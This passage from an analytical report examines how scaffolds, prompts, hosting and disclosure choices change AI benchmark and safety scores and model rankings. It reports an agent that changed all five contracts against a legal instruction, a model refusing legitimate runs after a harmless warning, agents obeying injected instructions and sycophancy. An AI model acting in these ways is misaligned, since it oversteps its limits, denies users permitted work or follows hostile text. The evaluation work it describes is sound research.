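A further experiment gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open form. In open form, the safe rate was 19.6 points higher on sycophancy, 5.7 points higher on TruthfulQA and 4.8 points higher on BBQ. The March version reported a BBQ gap of 16.2 points. On MMLU, which tests knowledge, scores were 9.2 points lower in open form, presumably because the models could no longer recognise the right answer in a list.

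These results make the map-reduce loss harder to explain, because if open questions produce safer answers, dropping the options should have raised the safe rate on BBQ and TruthfulQA. A more likely cause is the mismatch between the two stages: the workers answered an open question, and the final call then had to use their answers to choose one of the options.

When Gringras kept the form of the question fixed, switching from direct calls to map-reduce typically changed the safe rate by less than 2 points. Every call in this experiment received the full question, including any options, so the result doesn't measure the harm from removing the options.

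The form of the question can change the ranking too. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led Opus 57.1% to 42.1% with multiple-choice questions, but Opus led 75.0% to 60.0% with open ones. As with the three versions of MMLU in 2023, the leader depended on how the evaluator collected the answer. Scoring may have contributed, because a language model graded the open answers while a program checked the multiple-choice ones.

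### Why a scaffold share of 0.5% can mislead

Gringras also divided the variance in the pass-or-fail results by source. The benchmark accounts for 15.1%, the model for 1.5% and the scaffold for 0.5%. Interactions account for a further 1.9% (model and benchmark), 1.5% (scaffold and benchmark) and 0.5% (model and scaffold). Most of the remaining variance is between individual answers in the same configuration and benchmark. Before the corrections, an early dashboard for *Safety Under Scaffolding* showed 19.3% for the benchmark, 8.1% for the model and 0.4% for the scaffold.

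The 0.5% share of variance is small even though it includes the 7.3-point loss. About 74% of all answers were safe, so the variance of a single answer is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The four configurations differ from direct calls by 0, −0.8, −0.8 and −7.3 points, and the variance of those four numbers is about 0.0009, or roughly 0.5% of 0.19. Almost any effect looks small on this scale, including the choice of model.

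Averages can also hide large effects that cancel out. The first three columns below give safe rates for direct calls, and the last gives the sycophancy results under map-reduce. The first two columns come from samples of 300 questions.

| Model | BBQ | TruthfulQA | Sycophancy | Sycophancy, map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.3% | 98.3% | 49.0% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 92.7% | – | – |
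| Llama 4 Maverick | 93.0% | 69.0% | 11.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 90.7% | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.3% | 79.7% | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 88.7% | 83.7% | 32.2% | 33.4% |

On sycophancy, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama gained 18.8. Opus fell from first to third of five models, and GPT-5.2 took the lead by more than 12 points. With 500 questions per model, that lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

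Map-reduce changed the question differently for each model because the models wrote their own sub-questions. Opus's sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in about half of cases, and Llama's did in about a quarter. When Opus's sub-questions mentioned them, its final answer resisted the user's opinion only 18.7% of the time, compared with 46.0% otherwise. This is only a correlation and doesn't show that the mentions caused the difference, since the original questions in those cases may have been harder.

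The critic lowered scores by an average of 0.8 points, but some individual changes were much larger. With the critic, GPT-5.2 lost 11.9 points on BBQ, while DeepSeek lost 9.6 points on BBQ and gained 9.7 on TruthfulQA.

The wording of the scaffold's prompts may partly explain this. In a separate test, Gringras ran models through a four-call chain and changed only the instructions. Strongly worded instructions to look for bias lowered BBQ scores by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Models chose "unknown" more often even when the text gave the answer. Similar instructions to look for misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score, by up to 18.7 points. The order of the six models hardly changed on either benchmark, because the models that lost most on BBQ were already near the bottom and those that gained most on TruthfulQA started well behind the others.

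The dashboard's claim that rankings "reverse completely" between benchmarks is too strong, since Opus leads on all three benchmarks in the table. Kendall's tau between the BBQ and TruthfulQA orders, calculated from these scores, is 0.47, mostly because Llama drops from third to last. A larger reversal occurs on the refusal benchmark. GPT-5.2 ranked second on sycophancy, but it refused 57.1% of the harmless requests on the refusal benchmark, so its overall score there can't have been above about 57%, well below the six-model average of 74.5%.

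### Success and safety in a simulated office

Agents can do unsafe things as well as say them. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, and Google Calendar, Docs and Drive. Twenty tasks measure whether agents complete ordinary work. Another 24 test whether they take harmful actions, such as forwarding confidential figures or obeying instructions hidden in a document. A program compares the services' databases before and after each run, and harmful actions receive a negative score.

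The researchers varied two parts of the scaffold. One was a set of skills, files that explain the commands for each service. The other was a prompt with five safety rules and five rules for carrying out tasks. These are the results for six models in one scaffold, OpenClaw, with both additions:

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Safety tasks with a harmful action | Safety tasks completed safely |
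|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% | 50% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% | 26% |

Ranking the top five models by how rarely they acted harmfully almost reverses their order (tau = −0.7). But neither order is reliable, because no two models differed statistically significantly after correction for multiple tests. For example, the 95% interval for Opus's rate of harmful actions is 8% to 40%.

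A low rate of harmful actions can also mean that an agent did very little. Without the skills and prompt, no model acted harmfully in more than 4% of safety runs, but none completed more than 8% of the ordinary tasks. The last column shows safe completion, which requires the agent to do the job without causing harm. Ranking the models by safe completion gives nearly the same order as ranking them by success on the ordinary tasks.

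Adding the skills and prompt raised success by 39 to 63 points, while the top five models differed by only 10 points. Part of that gain came from changing what the task tested. Agents without skills made more than a thousand errors by inventing commands, so their scores partly measured whether they could guess the syntax. Li and colleagues also refined the skills and prompt on these same tasks, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones.

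Skills also made agents more capable of harm, and the prompt partly offset this. Flash-Lite in Google's Gemini CLI acted harmfully in 48% of safety runs with skills alone and 33% with skills and the prompt. The safety rules sometimes backfired. In one run, Sonnet noticed a legal instruction not to amend some contracts, classified it as an attempt to override the user's request, and changed all five.

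### Checking that the question arrives intact

Before concluding that a scaffold affects safety, an evaluator needs to confirm that it gives the model the question, the answer options and any evidence, and that the scoring code reads the answers correctly. The evaluator can't detect a failure in any of these steps from the final score alone.

Gringras found two more such faults while testing commercial scaffolds. In one case, a scaffold appeared to beat another by 48 points on questions about AI. The scoring code searched for a capital letter, so when an answer began "I can determine that", it recorded "I" as the chosen option. Fixing this reduced the gap to 15 points.

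In the other case, four models in three scaffolds never chose "unknown" on BBQ because the software had left the answer options out of the prompt. The result had looked like strong evidence that scaffolds make models more biased.

Li and colleagues found a related problem in their simulated office. GPT-5.4 refused to continue in 39 OpenClaw runs after the test software displayed the warning "Authentication is disabled", but it continued after the same warning in Codex. Its low rate of harmful actions in OpenClaw therefore partly reflects refusals triggered by the test software.

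## How evaluators can control and report these settings

In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Each company published a table comparing its model with rivals. On DeepSWE v1.1, a set of 113 long programming tasks, Muse Spark scored 75.4%, Astra 74.1% and Fable 67.4%. Marie (2026) pointed out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that these scores come from separate experiments, run under conditions the companies only partly disclosed, although they look like places on one leaderboard.

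### What the launch tables left out

The companies' main pages are Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). They state different things:

| | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Max for the new model | The best score "at any effort", usually without naming the level | Max unless noted; medium on FrontierCode |
| Attempts per task | Not stated | Mostly not stated | Five unless noted |
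| Scaffold | Not stated | Described for a few benchmarks | Named for some benchmarks, but not for DeepSWE |
| Margin of error | None | None | On some benchmarks |
| Source of rivals' scores | Not stated | Stated for a few benchmarks | Mostly rivals' own reports and public leaderboards |

Meta published more detail in a separate document. According to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026), an article from a web-development firm, Meta ran DeepSWE in mini-SWE-agent and took its rivals' scores from the public leaderboard, which uses the same scaffold. The comparison is therefore fairer than it appears from the main page. Still, Muse Spark's lead over Claude Opus 5 in Meta's table is 1.4 points, which equals fewer than two tasks. Customers also couldn't yet use the max setting that produced the score.

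A benchmark's name doesn't guarantee that two tables describe the same test. These are the scores each company published for two older models:

| Benchmark and model | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 18.1% | 46.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0 with partial credit, Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.3% |

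OpenAI attributes part of the OSWorld difference to its use of a subset of tasks that work offline, and to Anthropic's changes to some tasks and their grading. None of the three pages explains the AutomationBench gap. Comparing each model with Opus 5 suggests that Astra is ahead of Muse Spark, since Astra beat Opus 5 by 14.5 points in OpenAI's table, while Muse Spark scored slightly below it in Meta's. A reader who combined the tables would instead put Muse Spark well ahead, because it scored 49.6% in Meta's table and Astra scored 41.4% in OpenAI's.

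A setting that adds 20 points to every model's score can still bias a comparison and reorder the models if a table combines scores from an evaluation that used the setting with scores from one that didn't. The ranking stays the same when one evaluator applies the setting to all the models.

On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary test files. OpenAI says the instruction resembles part of the prompt in its Codex product, and that it didn't optimise the wording for the test. Anthropic found that a similar instruction reduced Fable 5.1's out-of-scope edits, which FrontierCode penalises, but reported the model's score without it. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 53.3% to 50.9% on the main set of tasks, and the instruction could account for some or all of that lead.

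Of the three, only Anthropic gave margins of error, and they may be too small. It reports a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks, each attempted 10 or 15 times. That matches what you get by treating all 660 or 990 attempts as separate tasks. But attempts at the same task aren't independent, and if the 66 tasks are a sample of terminal work in general, the true standard error could be as high as 6 points. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points on this benchmark.

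### One scaffold, each model's own, or several

An evaluator comparing models can run them all in one common scaffold, run each in the scaffold that suits it best, or run every model in each of several scaffolds (a crossed design).

Testing every model in the same scaffold is inexpensive and easy to repeat, and it prevents companies from gaining an advantage by tuning their own software. The results support the claim that model A did better than model B in that scaffold. The main objection is that the shared scaffold may suit some models better than others.

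ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games became the test case for this objection after OpenAI turned on its two settings and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why ARC Prize's deliberately minimal scaffold had lowered Sol's score. The scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI, however, trains its models to keep their reasoning and to summarise long histories.

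In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize then tested Astra at six effort levels in both kinds of scaffold. Scores ranged from 17.5% (low effort) to 62.7% (max) in the standard scaffold, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in the one with OpenAI's features. Because the range was 45 points in one scaffold and 3 in the other, readers learn little from the effort level unless the evaluator also reports the scaffold, and vice versa.

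ARC Prize defends the minimal scaffold by arguing that a future general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. It treats a model's performance with its developer's features as a separate question, and now publishes both results with labels. Publishing both seems right, since neither score is wrong.

Comparing scores from different scaffolds can mislead readers. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both from the standard scaffold. A footnote disclosed that Astra had used a different one, but the contrast with Sol spread without that caveat. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage left it out. In the standard scaffold at high effort, the level at which Opus 5 ran, Astra scored 54.8%, which cut its lead over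 Opus 5 from about 70 points to about 25. It is unknown whether Opus 5 would gain as much from a scaffold built around Anthropic's own features.

Running each model in its developer's scaffold avoids the objection and tests something closer to what customers buy. Some developers now train a model and its scaffold together. In an announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Meta says it trained Muse Spark 1.2 alongside its coding agent, Muse Code, so the two would perform best together. A generic scaffold could underrate such a model.

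However, this design only supports claims about complete systems. Anthropic compares its models' Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores in Claude Code with Sol's 37.3% in Codex CLI, so readers can't tell how much of any difference comes from the models rather than the products. The developer's scaffold also isn't always the best one for its model. On SWE-Test, Kimi and Qwen models did far better in Claude Code than in their own developers' products.

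If the claim is about the most each model can do, the evaluator has to search equally hard for a good setup for every model. A company testing its own model against rivals has little reason to put that much effort into the rivals' setups. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, which covers the first Muse Spark, describes one remedy. For each rival, Meta reported the higher of the rival's published score and Meta's own reproduction, and it used the highest effort setting for every model. For coding and agent benchmarks, though, it relied mainly on published scores, so the scaffolds could still differ.

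A crossed design is the only one of the three that measures interactions. It can show that model A tends to do better than model B across the scaffolds tested, and where it doesn't. It is the most expensive design, and its average depends on which scaffolds the evaluator includes. One broken pairing of model and scaffold can distort that average. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, for example, o3 solved none of 50 tasks with the generalist scaffold. An evaluator should check for a technical fault before counting such a zero, and report the results with and without it.

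A cheaper compromise is to run each model twice, once in a common scaffold and once in its developer's own scaffold, as ARC Prize has begun to do. If the models rank in the same order both times, readers have some reason to trust the ranking.

Future AGI's *Coding Agent Harness Benchmarks* (2026), an article from a company that sells evaluation software, summarises similar advice from OpenAI to outside evaluators. A controlled comparison should use the same tasks, scoring and budget for each system, with either one shared scaffold or a fixed set of scaffolds chosen in advance. A claim about the best a system can do should describe the scaffold, tools and budget that produced the result. Leaderboards don't always stick to one of these two approaches. Scale AI ran Claude Opus 4.5 in SWE-Agent for its SWE-bench Pro ranking, but several newer models in the same table ran in mini-SWE-agent.

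### Spending 600 rollouts

Suppose an evaluator can run at most 600 rollouts to compare four models, which gives each model 150. The evaluator could test each model on 150 tasks in one scaffold or on 50 tasks in each of three scaffolds.

If two of the models both score near 50% and disagree on 30% of the tasks, the paired standard error of the gap between them, with 150 tasks in one scaffold, is √(0.30 / 150), or 4.5 points. A lead of about 9 points would be enough to say one model does better in that scaffold.

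With 50 tasks in three scaffolds, the error within any one scaffold is √(0.30 / 50), or 7.7 points. Averaging over the scaffolds reduces this, but not to the 4.5 points that 150 different tasks would give, because each scaffold uses the same 50 tasks and some of them favour one model in every scaffold. If half of the variance comes from such tasks and half from random variation between rollouts, the error of the average is √(0.15 / 50 + 0.15 / 150), or 6.3 points.

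The calculation so far favors the single scaffold, but it ignores how the gap varies between scaffolds. Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 8 points across scaffolds. The gaps on two scaffolds would then typically differ by about 11 points, as they did for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on GAIA. For a claim about scaffolds in general, this variation adds 8² = 64 to the squared error of the single-scaffold design but only 8² / 3 ≈ 21 to that of the three-scaffold design.

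The table gives the resulting standard errors in points. For the last column, the evaluator randomly divides 150 tasks into three groups of 50 and runs each group in a different scaffold. Every model still attempts every task once.

| What the evaluator wants to know | 150 tasks, one scaffold | The same 50 tasks in three scaffolds | 150 tasks divided among three scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap in one particular scaffold | 4.5 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
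| The average gap over the scaffolds tested | 4.5 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| The average gap over similar scaffolds in general | 9.2 | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| How much the gap changes between two scaffolds | No estimate | 7.7 | 11.0 |

Testing in a single scaffold is best for a company that has already decided to use that scaffold. The evaluator would see an error of 4.5 points, but the data wouldn't show that the error for a broader claim is twice as large. If the gap varied by less than about 5.5 points between scaffolds, testing in a single scaffold would give a smaller error than testing 50 tasks in three scaffolds, even for the broader claim, but an evaluator who has tried only one scaffold can't know how much the gap varies.

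Repeating the same 50 tasks is the better way to detect an interaction, because differences between the tasks cancel out. Even so, the gap between two models would have to change by about 15 points from one scaffold to another before chance was an unlikely explanation. This design would detect the sharp drop in OpenAI models' scores with the generalist scaffold, but would miss most of the smaller effects found in other studies.

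For the same number of rollouts, dividing the tasks gives the best estimate of which model is better overall. It reveals interactions poorly, and its scores aren't comparable with published results from a single scaffold. It also takes as much work to set up as the full crossed design.

Six hundred rollouts are too few to rank four closely matched models under any of the three designs. For the broadest claim, the smallest convincing lead is about 18 points with one scaffold, 15 with the crossed design and 12 or 13 with the divided one. These figures depend on the assumed 8-point variation, and three popular scaffolds aren't a random sample of all scaffolds.

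### Versions, providers and machines

Other conditions, including the benchmark itself, can change without anyone intending it. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released the repaired set as version 2.1. Scores for 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their order hardly changed (Spearman correlation 0.958), so the repairs acted mostly as a main effect. Mixing the two versions in one table would still distort the comparison. Meta used version 2.1 for Muse Spark 1.3, while OpenAI and Anthropic used 4.0, on which Opus 5 scores about 35 points lower than on 2.1.

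A model can also change while keeping the same name. When Anthropic re-released Claude Fable 5 with additional safeguards, Mercor, a company that runs benchmarks of professional work, tested it again. Its score fell from 69.7% to 50.3% on the part of Mercor's software benchmark that involves diagnosing faults from monitoring data, but by only 2 points on the part that involves connecting systems. Its score on a separate benchmark of office work barely changed. Fable 5 kept first place on the software benchmark, 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8. If its original lead had been smaller, it might have lost first place, and a reader who saw only the name "Fable 5" wouldn't have known why.

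The company hosting a model is another source of error, especially for open-weight models, which many companies host. Epoch AI ran several of them through different hosts on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 science questions, and every model's results varied by host. Some hosts rejected requests because of traffic limits, and others returned empty or truncated answers. The problems were worse for newer models than for established ones, which puts new models at a disadvantage when people most want to rank them.

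How the evaluator handles those errors also matters. In this experiment, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and marked the answer wrong if it still failed, to expose unreliable hosts. For its published rankings, it normally retries until no errors remain. An evaluator who compared models under the first rule would also be ranking their hosts.

The interface through which a program calls a model can change the model's score. Epoch AI cites a report by the Chinese developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard format most hosts offer.

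Sampling settings seem to matter less, at least on simple tests. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. The four testing libraries that Epoch AI compared set it to 0, 0.5 or 1 by default. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one open model on GPQA Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That range could be chance, because the test has so few questions and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much. Temperature is easy to report, but this evidence gives no reason to expect it to reorder models.

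An agent's score depends partly on the computer it runs on. The agent may need to install software, compile a program or train a small model, and even a good plan can fail if memory or time runs out. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 points between the most and least generous hardware settings, a difference that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time. Many neighbouring models on coding leaderboards are separated by less than that.

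Terminal-Bench used the same method to set the limits for version 4.0. Its developers ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than necessary, then chose limits that didn't affect the results. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and answers that exceed the output cap. Anthropic considers the new version more stable and less sensitive to the scaffold, because scaffolds differ in memory use.

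A cap on the number of steps can have a similar effect. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% and Astra 39.0% on a set of 20 recent flaws in Google's Chrome browser, but adds that the benchmark's limit of 300 turns held Sol back. Looser limits roughly doubled Sol's score to 11.5%, but Astra's lead was too large for this to change the ranking.

### Refusals and substitute models

On security benchmarks, a provider's filter could decide a model's rank. When a filter flags a request to a Fable model, another model may answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how this affected tests of Fable 5. In Anthropic's own products, including Claude Code, a flagged request went automatically to Opus 4.8, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. Through the API, the same request produced a refusal unless the evaluator had turned on a fallback. Two evaluators could therefore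 run the same tasks but score different mixtures of models.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) handles this well by giving results under both rules. Fable 5.1 scored 85.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with older Claude models as fallbacks, and 79.0% when every attempt that used a fallback counted as a failure. On SRE Bench, fallbacks helped with 195 of 262 tasks, and counting those attempts as failures lowers the score from 22.9% to 10.7%. Neither SRE Bench score is a good measure of Fable's skill, since another model helped with about three quarters of the tasks.

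Anthropic also tested Fable with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.1. The two share the same weights (the numbers that training produces), but Mythos scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable scored 55.8%. Astra scored 57.9%, so it leads Fable in OpenAI's table but would have trailed Mythos. For two security and computer-use benchmarks, however, the scores that OpenAI lists for Fable come from Mythos, according to a footnote. Fable is the right comparison for a member of the public choosing a model, while Mythos is the right one for someone assessing how capable the underlying model is.

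### What independent evaluators publish

Independent evaluators already disclose many of these settings. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the number of tasks, the number of repeats (one to five), the scoring method, the weight and whether the tasks are private for each of the nine tests in its overall index. The weights aren't proportional to sample size. A set of 70 terminal-based science tasks, each run three times, counts for 15% of the index, as much as a set of 3,000 factual questions. Even with repeats, the smaller set adds much more uncertainty to the index.

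Version numbers matter too. OpenAI's launch table uses version 4.1.1 of this index, on which Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 and Astra 61.2. The current version is 5.0. According to Future AGI, Artificial Analysis has revised its separate index of coding agents five times since May 2026, so scores from June and October come from different tests.

Terminal-Bench's leaderboard has separate columns for the agent, the model and the effort level. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* gives results for combinations of model and agent, because the agent can affect the score so much. Reporting results this way makes it harder to mistake a system's score for a model's, though results are still missing for combinations that nobody has run.

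The International Network's guidance fits these practices. It recommends scoring every model identically but lets the other settings depend on the question, which rules out a single standard setup for all evaluations.

*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* proposes a common format for such reports. It divides an agent's performance among the model, the scaffold and the "world" (the workspace and outside knowledge available to the agent). Its template covers a system's identity, policy, budget and trace. The paper applies the template to public reports that AI systems had solved open mathematical problems, and finds that they lacked information needed to separate the model's contribution from that of its surroundings. The "world" category is useful because a description of the scaffold can be complete and still omit that an agent had a proof checker, a library of earlier results or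 internet access. The template can show that information is missing, but estimating how much each part contributed still takes an experiment that changes one part at a time.

### A reporting checklist

Most of the errors in the preceding studies would have been easier to catch if the published results had included these details:

| What to report | The error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Whether the claim is about a model or a complete system, and which scaffolds each model ran in | Crediting a model with its scaffold's contribution |
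| Who produced each score, and when | Reading a table of borrowed scores as one experiment |
| Benchmark version and the number of tasks scored | Comparing results from different tests |
| Exact model version, host and interface | Blaming a model for a changed release or a faulty host |
| Prompts, tools and any instructions added for the benchmark | Missing help that only one model received |
| Effort setting, how the evaluator chose it, and the tokens and cost per task | Treating equal labels as equal work, or rewarding the luckiest of several settings |
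| Limits on time, turns, output, memory and processing power, and the rule for retries | Mistaking an interrupted attempt for a lack of ability |
| Refusals and fallbacks, with the score counted both ways | Confusing a provider's policy with a model's skill |
| Attempts per task, and an interval for each difference that allows for the choice of tasks | Ranking models on chance |
| Results for every task, with logs where they are safe to publish | Overlooking leaked answers, missing answer options and broken tests |
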